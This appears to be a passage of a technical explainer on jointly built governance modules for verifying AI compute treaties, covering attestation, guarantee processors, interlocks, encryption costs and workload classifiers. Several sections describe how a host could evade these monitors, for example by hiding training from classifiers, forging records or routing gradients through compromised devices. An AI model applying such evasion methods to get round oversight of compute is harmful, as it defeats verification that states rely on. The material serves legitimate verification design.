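# Jointly built governance modules outside the AI chip, and how far they replace trust in the chip vendor

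## Why the trusted part might be moved off the accelerator

A governance module is a device, separate from the AI chips it monitors, that measures, certifies or limits their use under an agreement. The idea comes from work on arms-control-style deals over AI, in which rival states would accept limits on what they train or run, and each would want evidence that the other was complying. When the states build the module jointly, they design or inspect it together so that neither has to trust the other's equipment without checking it. It would be simpler to rely on the chips themselves, since recent AI chips can already produce signed reports about the code they are running. But a foreign government that relied on those reports would have to take a good deal on the chipmaker's word.

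Accelerators are chips, such as NVIDIA's graphics processing units (GPUs), that do the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. Besides arithmetic units, an accelerator contains several control processors, which start the chip, manage its memory and handle its encryption keys. These run firmware, low-level code that a device normally accepts only if its manufacturer has signed it. NVIDIA signs its firmware with a private key that it keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the chip does so before running the firmware.

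A valid signature shows where code came from, but not which of the many versions NVIDIA has signed is running on a particular chip, and a distant state cannot inspect the chip in person. Attestation lets it check remotely. The device produces a signed statement about what it is and what code it is running, and the remote party verifies that statement. Typically one layer of code measures the next before starting it, and the chain starts from a root of trust, a component that everyone assumes behaves correctly. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, the Internet Engineering Task Force's general model of attestation, use the term for components that someone, usually the manufacturer, must vouch for because the device generates no evidence about them.

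### One attestation, from key to verdict

NVIDIA has published only an outline of how its chips do this. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the process for the H100 accelerator from NVIDIA's open driver code and from intercepted messages between the software and the chip.

At the factory, NVIDIA burns a different secret key into fuses in each chip. It also issues a certificate, which is a signed note tying the matching public key to that chip. Another certificate authenticates the key that signed this one, and so on up to a root certificate that NVIDIA signs for itself.

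When the chip powers on, code fixed permanently in the silicon starts first, then loads the firmware and checks its signature. The chip derives a new key pair, the attestation key, from the fused secret and measurements of the firmware. A measurement is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the code changes, so altered firmware would produce a different key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which completes a chain of five certificates.

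A checking program, running in an encrypted virtual machine on the server's ordinary processor, requests the certificate chain. Two of the certificates come from the GPU and three from the driver. The program discards the driver's root certificate and uses its own copy, since a compromised driver could have supplied a false one. It then verifies each signature and checks with an NVIDIA online service whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

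If the chain is valid, the program requests the report, which is signed with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records and data identifying the driver and firmware versions. The program then downloads reference files for those versions from another NVIDIA service. These files list the hashes a healthy chip should show, and the program checks their certificates too. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* describes a field that records whether the revocation service's reply contains the random number sent with the request, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one. Finally, the program compares the report with the reference hashes. The GPU passes only if every hash matches, and the user can then use it for confidential data.

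Gu and colleagues could test only one GPU at a time. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a scheme for Blackwell, the generation after the H100's. The scheme covers several GPUs and encrypts the links between them. A remote party checks two reports together, one from Intel for the server's processor and one from NVIDIA for the GPU.

Bringing in another company spreads trust less than one might hope. Intel's own attestation service forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's verification service and passes back the answer, so NVIDIA both makes the chip and judges the evidence about it. A physically separate security chip also changes little by itself. Some NVIDIA systems already have one, which the company calls an external root of trust, but according to NVIDIA's documentation, its certificates lead back to an NVIDIA root and the company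 supports no others.

### What the verifier has to believe about the vendor

The host owns and runs the accelerators, and the verifier wants evidence about what the host is doing with them. In a two-way agreement, each state is both host and verifier.

For the good verdict above to mean anything to a verifier, it has to believe several things that the exchange cannot show:

- Nobody at the vendor or its suppliers kept a copy of the fused key, and nobody has extracted it since.
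- The vendor's certificate authority has certified only keys that sit inside genuine chips.
- The silicon matches its description, so that the permanent start-up code measures everything it should and the chip reports the results unaltered.
- The firmware behind the reference hashes is harmless. A match shows that the chip is running what the vendor released and says nothing about what that code does.
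- The vendor's online services give true answers to whoever asks.
- The chip's protections hold against the people who have it in their hands.

The beliefs about keys matter most. Gloria Z (2026) points out in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* that whoever holds a device's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports for any measurements they like without having the chip. Even careful signature checks can't detect this, because the signatures are real.

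The beliefs about silicon and firmware are hard to test from outside. Much of the H100's confidential-computing system is closed, and Gu and colleagues could not determine which of its internal processors performs attestation, because an NVIDIA talk and the company's patents indicated different ones. They also scanned about four million register locations on a chip in its protected mode. Nearly all returned zero, as they should, but 1,042 gave other values, and NVIDIA has not fully documented what those registers do. This isn't evidence of a back door, but it shows how little even a determined outsider can rule out.

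Under a treaty, the host also has the hardware in its own building for years. Chip makers designed these protections mainly for cloud customers, who worry about a snooping operator or a hacked server, and NVIDIA's threat model excludes sophisticated attacks such as opening the chip package to probe its wiring. *TEE.fail* documents how, in 2025, researchers with physical access to the hardware defeated commercial trusted execution environments, the isolated areas of a chip that such reports depend on.

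These problems don't make attestation useless. Gloria Z thinks most of the security flaws can be fixed through years of attack and repair, and notes that some commercial products already use open designs for security chips. But there is no settled solution to the problem of where the keys come from. There is also a political problem. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya thinks it unlikely that rival states will trust commercial vendors to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendors' own. A neutral inspectorate could in theory replace the vendor, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, expect that a body all the major powers trust would be extremely difficult to find or create.

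Better chips alone would also leave a gap, because an attestation covers only one deployment. The host can present a flawless report for one virtual machine while a second, undeclared one runs something else. Gloria Z roughly calculates that a host diverting 1% of the capacity of a data centre with 10,000 GPUs, each doing 10^15 operations a second, would have 10^17 operations a second to use. At that rate, it would take a little under four months to reach 10^24 operations, the strict limit on training in one draft treaty. The verifier therefore needs some account of everything the accelerators did, including any work the host wants to hide.

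### Two opposite fears

The verifier fears that the host will hide workloads. Cankaya plans for the worst case, in which the host is a government acting together with all its domestic companies. On this view, the hardest violation to catch is using a permitted model for a forbidden purpose, because from outside it looks much like permitted use.

The host fears theft. Its data centres hold model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model), code, training data and customer records. The verifier is a rival with first-rate intelligence services, and it could easily hide a spying device inside a monitoring device.

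These fears call for opposite design choices, because a verifier that sees more can catch more cheating but can also steal more. Neither side should build the module alone, since the host could build one that records only innocent activity and the verifier could build one that leaks data. This is the main reason to build it jointly, and it would hold even if every chip vendor were honest.

### Deterring a cheater who wants to stay hidden

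Stopping every conceivable attack by a state on hardware in its own possession is probably hopeless, so the designs aim lower and assume a covert adversary, a party that will cheat only if it expects not to be caught.

The concept comes from cryptography, where researchers had mostly studied two kinds of opponent. A semi-honest opponent follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, which is too optimistic an assumption for rival states. A malicious opponent may do anything, and defending against it takes a lot of computation. Aumann and Lindell (2010), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, proposed a model in between, which they thought suited business, politics and diplomacy, where parties do cheat but must avoid the embarrassment of exposure. Their definition contains a number ε, the deterrence factor, between 0 and 1. If some strategy would let a party cheat successfully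 with probability p, the honest parties must detect cheating with probability at least ε × p. Cheating may still succeed under this definition, which guarantees only that the cheater runs a known risk of exposure.

This makes the protocols more efficient. In one of the paper's protocols, one party prepares several scrambled copies of a computation, and the other opens all but one to check them. With three copies, and a matching setting elsewhere in the protocol, ε is one half. With ten, it is about nine tenths.

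Aumann and Lindell note that a cheater may weigh the risk of being caught against the benefit. Cankaya turns this into a condition that is easy to work with. Let P be the chance of detection, C the cost to the cheater of being caught, and G the gain from cheating. Deterrence works when

P × C > G.

If exposure would cost a state five times what it stood to gain, P has to exceed 20%. This assumes the cheater keeps its gain even when caught. If exposure also wipes out the gain, for example because the other side seizes the illicit model, P only has to exceed G / (G + C), or about 17% in the same example.

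Engineers cannot set C, because it depends on what other states would actually do if they discovered a violation. A government that believes a secret AI project would win it a decisive advantage may also put G so high that no realistic C matches it, and such a government can no longer usefully be described as a covert adversary. P is also a problem, because a failed check might come from a software fault or a stray bit-flip, and a host that can plausibly blame a malfunction faces little penalty when caught. Cankaya also warns that an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the monitoring system and use only its most reliable tricks on the real one.

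Still, a covert adversary gives the verifier one great advantage: it needs to catch only a single instance. That makes random sampling powerful. Suppose the verifier checks a randomly chosen fraction s of all recorded items, where an item might be one job or one batch of network traffic, and suppose m of the items are illicit. Each illicit item escapes with probability 1 − s. All of them escape with probability (1 − s)^m. The chance of catching at least one is therefore about

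1 − (1 − s)^m.

If s is 1%, a host with one illicit item has a 1% chance of being caught. That chance reaches the 20% in the example above with only 23 illicit items, and rises to 63% with 100 and 95% with 300. Sampling would therefore be very likely to detect a training run spread over thousands of recorded items, but would nearly always miss a single forbidden query to a permitted model. This makes it much better suited to limits on bulk computing than to bans on rare acts.

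The formula depends on three things. The host must fix its records before it learns which items the verifier will pick. It can do this with a hash commitment, a fingerprint of the data that reveals nothing useful about it but can later prove that nobody changed it. The check must also detect illicit items. One way is recomputation, running the declared job again on other hardware to see whether it gives the recorded output. If the check detects illicit items only half the time, s drops by half. Most important, the illicit work must be in the records. If it was never recorded, s is zero, and the formula gives zero however large m is.

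### Where else the trusted part could go

Any module therefore has to sit where the host cannot route work around it. Petrie and colleagues would place a small auditable computer, the guarantee processor, beside the accelerator to watch it and sign claims about its use. Cankaya would put network taps at the boundary of a group of servers. These devices copy or intercept all the traffic on a cable, but the verifier would receive only hashes of it. A secure enclosure, which several parties can seal, surrounds the accelerator and the module so that nobody can open or rewire them unnoticed.

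The designs can be combined, and the guarantee processor depends on an enclosure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, compared external devices with security features built into the chip. The built-in features could give the clearest view of what a chip is doing, but they come from suppliers that the verifier may not trust. Both sides could vet external devices and then add them to existing chips, including insecure ones. Baker and colleagues expected that a determined state could probably get around either kind until much more research and construction had been done.

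## Where a guarantee processor attaches and what it can see

The proposal for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG) has two parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure around it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) works through the engineering, much of which depends on where the processor connects. Deep inside the accelerator, the processor would get excellent data, but only the vendor can put it there. If the processor is instead on an external card, anyone can plug it in, but its readings arrive through hardware that the vendor designed and the host controls.

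### How the design developed

David Dalrymple of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency came up with the original concept. The August 2024 memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* described it as four layers: a secure processor to judge compliance, connections to supply it with data, tamper detection that disables the chip, and a power source that keeps everything working while the chip is unplugged. The memo required that there be no technically viable way to bypass the check and leave the chip usable, even through sophisticated tampering.

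Later that month, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) made this design more concrete in an interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. They put a separate processor chip beside each accelerator, which they thought outsiders could audit and trust more easily than a block inside a closed-source accelerator. They also thought one processor design could serve several kinds of accelerator. But a thief who intercepts accelerators before the processor is fitted gets unrestricted chips. To prevent this, the manufacturer could cryptographically pair each accelerator with its own processor, so that the accelerator won't run without it.

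Another, more practical reason was that the team expected to demonstrate the idea on an existing NVIDIA chip, as Dalrymple (2025) explained in *flexHEG*, a February talk. In a future chip, the processor could be an isolated block on the same die (piece of silicon), as Intel's Management Engine already is.

By 2025 the definition had broadened. Petrie and Aarne accept a tamper-evident enclosure, which leaves traces of interference for inspectors to find, when an agreement only requires evidence about past use. They also keep the processor and the enclosure functionally separate, partly so that different parties can design and make them. Two rival states could divide the work this way, but a hidden flaw in either half could still undermine the whole. The 2025 overview by Petrie and colleagues also separates the tamper-detection circuits from the guarantee processor, so that nobody can trigger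 the tamper response remotely.

### Five places to attach the processor

A reading is more trustworthy if the processor takes it inside the enclosure, and less trustworthy if it depends on parts that are easy to attack or hard to audit. The attachment points differ a lot in both respects.

A plug-in card requires the least from the chip vendor. It would attach through PCI Express (PCIe), the standard connection for adding devices to a server, and many servers have a free slot. In NVIDIA's NVL72, a rack that joins 72 Blackwell GPUs, each tray has eight slots for PCIe drives, and operators may not use them all. NVIDIA also lets other companies' devices read a GPU's memory directly, so a card could copy parts of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the chip that holds the model's weights and intermediate results.

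PCIe reads can give the card a lot of data, but they are not very secure. The data passes through several components on its way to the card, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a sophisticated attacker could substitute false data along the way. The reads also conflict with NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode, which protects the host's data by blocking direct reads from third-party devices. A host that turns on this mode also blocks the card, so NVIDIA would have to change the mode for the two to work together.

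The server's management module is also easy to replace. The Data Center Secure Control Module (DC-SCM) is a standard for a removable board that manages a server and its security. Operators can swap the board without replacing the motherboard, so a jointly built version could go into existing machines that follow the standard. The NVL72 nearly follows it, with a module that is slightly smaller but has the same electrical connections. Replacing the management module would also be less disruptive than replacing a network card, because the module has little effect on the accelerator's performance.

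A management module already receives power readings. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* describes HDEEM, a power-monitoring system that the computer maker Bull (now Atos) builds into its supercomputers. It samples the power of a whole server blade 1,000 times a second and the output of individual voltage regulators 100 times a second. Such readings show how hard a machine is working but reveal much less about what it is doing. A DC-SCM might also read HBM over PCIe, but it sits off the main data path, so an attacker could probably falsify its readings more easily than those of a network card.

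The network interface card connects a server to the data centre's wider network. It handles the traffic between servers directly, so it can see what was sent without relying on another component's report. Modern cards contain programmable processors and encryption hardware. They can also read HBM, though the same doubts apply about whether the data is genuine. NVIDIA's ConnectX-8 handles up to 800 gigabits, or 100 gigabytes (GB), a second.

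Amazon's Nitro system is a good precedent for using the card as a security boundary, since it uses Amazon's own cards to keep customers' virtual machines apart. Amazon is also fitting its own network cards to its NVL72 systems. Petrie and Aarne consider the card the most promising component for third parties to modify. However, the largest cloud companies already have their own network protocols and custom encryption hardware, which they could replace only at some cost.

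A guarantee processor inside HBM would have an even closer view. It could read weights directly, take snapshots and recompute samples of the accelerator's work. Its readings would not have to pass through a long chain of other components. Today's HBM has little or no programmable computing ability, but Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add it. All leading accelerators use HBM, so a design could transfer between vendors fairly easily. It would not help with existing machines, and the verifier would need some way to trust the memory maker.

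A guarantee processor can observe the most when it is a block on the accelerator chip itself. Signals that never leave the chip are very hard to intercept or alter, and an attacker would probably need advanced equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which can cut and rewire microscopic circuits. Putting the processor on the same die also means that nobody can divert the accelerators before the processor is installed. But adding a block requires a new chip and the vendor's help, which would take years.

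Turning a processor already on the chip into a guarantee processor would be quicker, because a firmware update could do it in machines already in use. NVIDIA reportedly puts 10 to 40 small control cores on each GPU. Some of them make up the GPU System Processor, which can access everything in the chip, including its memory controllers. However, NVIDIA would have to sign the update, and a rival state would find it hard to verify how the closed chip around the core behaves. This option provides the best data but loses most of the independence that the external module was meant to provide.

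### The interlock

Petrie and Aarne's strongest design is the interlock, a guarantee processor that sits on the accelerator's main data path. All data and instructions entering the enclosure, and all results leaving it, must pass through this processor. The design depends on the enclosure to block every other route.

An accelerator with altered firmware may misreport to a monitor how many operations it has performed. The interlock doesn't need the accelerator's reports to determine what data went in or came out, because it handles that data itself. The host can't use the accelerator's results until they leave the enclosure, and the interlock can record, encrypt or stop them. The designers can therefore treat the accelerator as a black box. Because they need to know less about its internals, they can adapt the module to a new chip more easily, and the vendor has fewer secrets to share.

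The interlock can't determine from the traffic alone how the accelerator spent its time between receiving an input and returning an output. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues treats the traffic and the processor's own clock cycles as the minimum that a verifier could trust. Those two are enough to set an upper limit on the number of operations the accelerator performed. An H100 has a rated peak of 1.98 × 10^15 eight-bit operations a second, so it can perform no more than about 1.7 × 10^20 in a day. A tighter limit requires measurements from inside the accelerator, which bring back some dependence on its firmware.

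A large AI job also runs on thousands of accelerators, each of which may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. To understand the job, the verifier needs to know how data moves between them. The interlock can provide this by controlling the encryption keys. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol, setting up a group of accelerators goes as follows:

1. The host declares which devices will send data to which others, identifying each by a unique number.
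2. Each guarantee processor reads this map and lists the devices to which it will send data.
3. It obtains their public keys, either from an outside governance system that approves the connections or from a table stored on the device.
4. It generates a random session key and loads it into the encryption hardware on its outgoing path.
5. It encrypts the session key separately for each approved recipient and sends it.
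6. The recipients decrypt the key, check the sender's approval if the rules require it, and load the key into the hardware on their incoming paths.

A device missing from the map receives nothing it can read, so the guarantee processors have a reliable record of the group's members. An agreement could use the same mechanism to limit the group's size.

A false entry in the table of public keys would let an impostor join. Accelerator manufacturers normally supply such tables. For a treaty, Petrie and Aarne suggest that every party monitoring the manufacture of the modules publish its own table, so that anyone can compare them. This partly addresses the worry that a single vendor could certify fake devices, but it works only if the parties can watch the modules being made.

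The protocol has other weak spots. Each sender uses one session key for all its recipients, because AI jobs often send the same data to many devices. An attacker who breaks into one device can use the keys stored there to read or forge traffic from every device that supplied a key. Some network switches also do arithmetic on the data passing through them, so they must decrypt it and would need their own guarantee processors.

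### Staying on the path without slowing it down

An interlock has to keep pace with each new generation of hardware because it delays the accelerator if it falls behind, whereas a passive monitor would miss some readings.

An interlock has to handle much more data the closer it sits to the chip. By Petrie and Aarne's figures, an H100 can exchange 128 GB a second with the broader network over PCIe, 900 GB a second with other GPUs over NVLink (NVIDIA's fast direct connection), and about 3,000 GB a second with its memory. An interlock in front of the memory would have to handle more than 20 times as much data as one on the PCIe connection. It would also have to fit into a very crowded space, where the physical layout affects how quickly the memory responds.

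Petrie and Aarne would ideally give the guarantee processor direct access to a simple part of the path, such as a buffer, and control over the encryption hardware, without making it run the whole connection. In a simpler version, the processor would read the buffer and leave encryption to another component. Both designs are easier to build than a processor that runs the whole connection, but the verifier must trust more of the surrounding circuitry.

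A network card is much easier to add than a memory interlock, but it counts as a true interlock only if it covers every exit. This is hard in the NVL72, where GPUs in different trays communicate through separate NVLink switches. An enclosure around one tray would have NVLink cables running through its wall, and the card couldn't monitor them. An enclosure around the whole rack would keep that traffic inside, but the network cards would then record only what enters and leaves the group of 72 GPUs, not what the GPUs send each other. The rack also has one network for storage and internet traffic and another for management, and both would need guarding.

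### How much encryption would cost

Any data that crosses the enclosure wall needs encryption, or an attacker could read or change it on the cable. Petrie and Aarne estimate the burden for the H100 by counting operations. The AES-256 cipher puts each byte through 14 rounds with roughly four operations in each, which they round to 50. Authentication, which lets the recipient detect changes, adds about half as much again. The total is around 75 operations per byte, so the share of the accelerator's capacity is

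bytes per second × 75 / (1.98 × 10^15).

| Traffic to encrypt | Bytes per second | Operations needed per second | Share of H100 capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe | 1.28 × 10^11 | 9.6 × 10^12 | about 0.5% |
| NVLink | 9 × 10^11 | 6.75 × 10^13 | about 3% |
| HBM | 3 × 10^12 | 2.25 × 10^14 | about 11% |

Petrie and Aarne's printed formula for PCIe mistakenly repeats the memory bandwidth, which would give 11%, but their stated answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB a second. The 2024 interim report had also reached about 3% for NVLink, using 60 operations per byte and leaving out authentication.

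These percentages are order-of-magnitude figures. Dedicated circuits would probably do the encryption, so the percentages are best read as a rough guide to the extra energy and board space. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would tolerate a cost increase of 1–2% in typical conditions, 5% to satisfy regulations and 20% with high-level political support. If the share of capacity translates roughly into cost, encrypting PCIe is easy to justify and encrypting NVLink is plausible under a treaty. Encrypting all memory traffic would be much harder to justify, but it is mostly unnecessary if the memory is inside the enclosure.

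The delay can also be small. With AES-GCM, the proposed combination of cipher and authentication, hardware can prepare the scrambling pattern before the data arrives. It then only has to combine the pattern with the data, and can send the authentication code separately a little later. Designers must ensure that the number used to start each pattern never repeats under the same key, since even one repetition could help an attacker work out secret information.

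If full encryption still takes too much computation, a protocol based on random checks needs less. Two devices share a secret seed that determines which blocks of data carry a genuine authentication code and which carry a fake one. The recipient checks only a random selection of the genuine codes. If one block in 100 carries a genuine code, the cryptographic work falls about a hundredfold. If the recipient checks half of those codes, someone who altered 100 blocks would have about a 39% chance of being caught, by the same sampling formula as for illicit jobs.

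This gives up all confidentiality, and a small change would usually go unnoticed. The encryption hardware would probably also have to run constantly, because bursts of activity could reveal which blocks carry genuine codes. Petrie and Aarne note that the uncertainty makes it much harder to reason about the security of the whole system.

### What newer accelerators change

The percentage depends on the ratio of data traffic to arithmetic. A new chip that doubles both would leave the percentage unchanged, although the interlock would have to run twice as fast.

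A bigger change is that vendors now build more of the encryption into their products. The H100 could already encrypt its PCIe traffic, with some added delay. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne reported only that NVIDIA had suggested Blackwell might encrypt NVLink as well. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* describes a scheme that existed by 2026 and encrypted the links between several Blackwell GPUs. Network cards with encryption hardware are also common. The engineering cost therefore looks like less of an obstacle than in 2024.

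The vendor's encryption can prevent the verifier from inspecting traffic between GPUs. If two GPUs agree on a key between themselves, an interlock outside them receives only encrypted data, whose bytes it can count and block but not read. For the interlock to read the data, either the guarantee processor would have to take part in the key exchange, which requires the vendor's cooperation, or the host would have to turn off the vendor's encryption and let the interlock encrypt the data instead.

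### Prototypes so far

Working hardware is far behind the designs. In August 2024, the interim report mentioned a proof of concept being built from off-the-shelf parts, with open-source hardware and software. The target cost was under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. The builders saw it as a starting point for other researchers and did not intend it to meet the full security requirements.

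Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of power use, but they give no results for how accurately it could identify a workload. Power is useful to measure because a host would find it difficult to falsify without physically modifying the equipment. It could also provide a check on other readings. For example, an accelerator that reports a light workload while drawing full power would warrant investigation.

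Ordinary laboratory instruments can measure power use in fine detail. *PowerSensor3*, by van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, presents an open-source meter that takes up to 20,000 readings a second, 20 times the rate at which HDEEM samples a server blade, and demonstrates it on GPUs among other devices. They built the meter to study energy efficiency, so their work doesn't show that it can expose a training run that the host is trying to disguise.

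*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a minimal tool that estimates how many operations a training run uses on a small NVIDIA computer. One common method multiplies the number of accelerators by the running time, the peak speed and an assumed level of utilisation. The tool adds live power and utilisation readings, so the verifier does not need to see the developer's code or data. But utilisation readings normally come from the chip itself, so a verifier could not trust them as much as readings from an independent power meter.

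Progress on flexHEG seems to have stalled. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, a forecasting blog's analysis from around early 2026, reports a successful demonstration of an early prototype in November 2024 and about $4 million in funding that month. It found no active flexHEG projects at the time of writing, which it attributes to hardware security being expensive and bringing in little revenue. The 2024 memo had expressed hope for compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

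The power-based devices stay off the accelerator's main data path, so they can't test the interlock's central idea. To test it, Petrie and Aarne propose starting with a standard programmable network card or a reconfigurable chip attached to a leading accelerator, and leaving the security and auditing requirements until later.

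## How the module turns measurements into a signed claim

Limits on AI training are usually numerical. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) lists eight proposals for international agreements, four of which set a strict ceiling, between 10^24 and 10^27, on the operations used to train a model. To certify that a run stayed below such a ceiling, the guarantee processor has to work out which accelerators took part and how much each contributed, without relying on the host's own report.

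Under one scheme in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), cloud providers would estimate each customer's total operations in the usual way, from chip numbers, speed and running time, and support the estimate with billing and usage records. But a state that owns the data centre can falsify those records. For example, 10,000 accelerators with a peak of 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 30 days, perform about 10^25 operations. If the host spends all of them on one training run but declares 80% as inference (running a finished model to answer queries), the records show only 2 × 10^24 training operations. Petrie and Aarne use the same false split as an example, and add that a host could also pass off one long training run as several unrelated ones.

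### Which accelerators are working together

The key exchange used to encrypt traffic between interlocks also gives the modules a record of which accelerators are in the group. An accelerator that the host left off its declared map may be plugged into the same switch, but without a session key it can't read the group's traffic or send messages that pass the authentication check. Its work can affect the result only if it enters as outside data, which the interlocks log separately.

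How much outsiders learn depends on where the processors look up each other's public keys. An approval service learns about every group before the work begins and can set limits on bandwidth or time. If the keys are in a table stored on the device, outsiders learn nothing at that stage. Petrie and Aarne expect a central service to reduce the amount of public-key cryptography, which could become a burden in very large clusters. If 10,000 accelerators had to send each other session keys directly, they would need nearly 100 million encrypted deliveries.

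Without the record, a host could report selectively. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) warn in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that measurements of a training run may be incomplete unless the verifier knows which devices were in the cluster. The host could submit genuine readings from half the accelerators and omit the rest, and every signature would still be valid.

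O'Gara and colleagues also describe how a host could get around the map. In data-parallel training, each group of accelerators works on its own share of the data, and the groups exchange only averaged gradients, the corrections to the model's weights. A host could declare two groups separate and secretly pass these gradients between them through a few compromised devices, without tampering with thousands of accelerators. This becomes easier as decentralised training improves and needs less bandwidth between groups.

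### Checking what the accelerators did

Petrie and Aarne consider four ways to show what the members computed, since a list of members doesn't show this. The easiest to build is to keep logs and have people audit them. The module takes snapshots of the accelerator's memory at random moments and stores their hashes. At the audit, the host hands over the full snapshots, along with the code and data that explain how each one led to the next. The auditors therefore get the model's weights, which most hosts wouldn't show a rival. The audit also takes a lot of skilled engineers' time, and may still miss a workload that the host has subtly designed to look compliant. The host could release the logs only after an incident, or after a delay, when the secrets are worth less.

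*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a more automated version of the audit. A company that fine-tunes models for clients records hashes of blocks of the computation, and a client recomputes selected blocks inside a trusted execution environment. But if that environment is a commercial one, the verifier would again have to trust a chip vendor's attestation.

Automatic scanning requires less of the host. Software in the module classifies the work from signs such as power draw, memory use and traffic patterns, and only the result has to leave the device. Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025 that researchers still needed to collect the data and build the classifiers, and several groups have since done so.

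In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on readings taken once a second from nine counters built into NVIDIA GPUs. It distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy across nine GPU models. They then disguised training using 20 families of methods and tested the classifier on each family after training it on the others. Detection fell to 43% on the hardest family, which mixed decoy inference with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights.

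The host's own software reads those counters, so it could replay readings from an innocent job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an H200 GPU. They separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. They also tried four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28–69%. A classifier trained on other disguises caught one of them, diluted LoRA, only 48–88% of the time. Adding a rule that detects the brief dip in power when the chip updates the weights raised this to at least 98%.

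A verifier can also learn what the permitted work looks like and flag everything else. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a test of this on one H200 with a small model, in which the monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained hidden training. The weak point is the reference recording of permitted work, which the verifier has to make on the host's chips. When Kimpson added 18 windows of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, the monitor missed one kind of hidden training completely. It raised no extra alarms on permitted work, so the verifier would have had no warning.

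Scanning may also work from outside the server room. In simulations of a whole facility's power, the method in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise, varying the amount of work in each training step, hid up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the method still caught at least 87% of these runs over a day. In small-scale training, this disguise also required 93–267% more computing to reach the same result.

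These are strong results for such cheap sensors, but a classifier can show only that training is happening, not how many operations went into a particular model. A jointly built module also has a specific problem. If both sides can examine the classifier, the host can privately test disguises against it until one works. Petrie and Aarne suggest updating the classifier periodically and running the new version on old logs, since a covert adversary can't be sure what a later version will find.

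A restricted programming framework would prevent some violations. The host could use the accelerator only through a fixed set of commands, none of which would perform a forbidden operation. Some commands might require the developer to enter details such as the model's size, and the module could check these without passing them on. Developers would have to adapt their work to the framework, and a bug in it could let a host bypass the rules. Adapting an existing tool such as PyTorch, a widely used library for building AI models, would save time, but its code was not designed to resist a host trying to do this.

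Petrie and Aarne most want researchers to develop the declared compute graph. The host declares each operation, such as multiplying two blocks of memory or sending the result to B, and the module checks a random portion. If the host declares everything in advance, the module can check the whole plan before it runs. But in some models, the data determines which part of the network is used, so the host would have to declare each operation as it happens.

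Checking a matrix multiplication takes much less computation than repeating it. If the host reports that P × Q = R, the module can pick a random vector x and test whether P(Qx) = Rx. For n × n matrices, this takes on the order of n² operations instead of n³. As *Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) explains, a wrong answer passes one test with a probability of at most 1/2, so it passes k independent tests with a probability of at most 2^−k, which is less than one in a million for k = 20.

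Even chips that run the same calculation correctly give slightly different answers, because they add numbers in different orders and round along the way. *TAO* (2025) therefore proposes a tolerance for each type of operation. A cheater could make small changes within these tolerances, but could not substitute a calculation whose answer is clearly different.

Petrie and Aarne think the guarantee processor should ideally be fast enough to double-check the work of one of the 192 processing blocks on a Blackwell chip. If it could recheck a random 1/192 of all operations, it would have about a 95% chance of catching at least one of 575 false ones, assuming the module reads the true contents of memory. Even if the declared operations are correct, the accelerator could still be doing undeclared work in its spare time. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) explores giving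 the chip puzzles and timing its answers, since a chip doing undeclared work may respond more slowly.

The graph also gets very large. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that each accelerator would add 10 kilobytes a second, so 100,000 of them would add a gigabyte a second. No single module could store all of this data for long.

### Counting operations across several chips

For a limit on total operations, the modules can manage with a much shorter record. In Petrie and Aarne's design, each interlock keeps a log of every device whose work could have influenced the data on its accelerator, with a count of operations for each. It works as follows:

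1. The host turns every accelerator off for long enough to clear its memory, then turns it back on.
2. Each interlock generates a new session number for itself and sets its counter to zero.
3. The interlock counts its own accelerator's operations and attaches its entire log to any data it sends.
4. When data arrives, the interlock adds any new devices to its log. If both logs contain a figure for the same device, it keeps the higher one.

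Here is an example with three accelerators. The numbers are invented, in arbitrary units.

| Event | Log at A | Log at B | Log at C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A performs 40 and sends the result to B | A 40 | A 40, B 0 | C 0 |
| B performs 25 and sends the result to A and C | A 40, B 25 | A 40, B 25 | A 40, B 25, C 0 |
| A performs 10 more and sends the result to C | A 50, B 25 | A 40, B 25 | A 50, B 25, C 0 |
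| C performs 30 and exports the model | A 50, B 25 | A 40, B 25 | A 50, B 25, C 30 |

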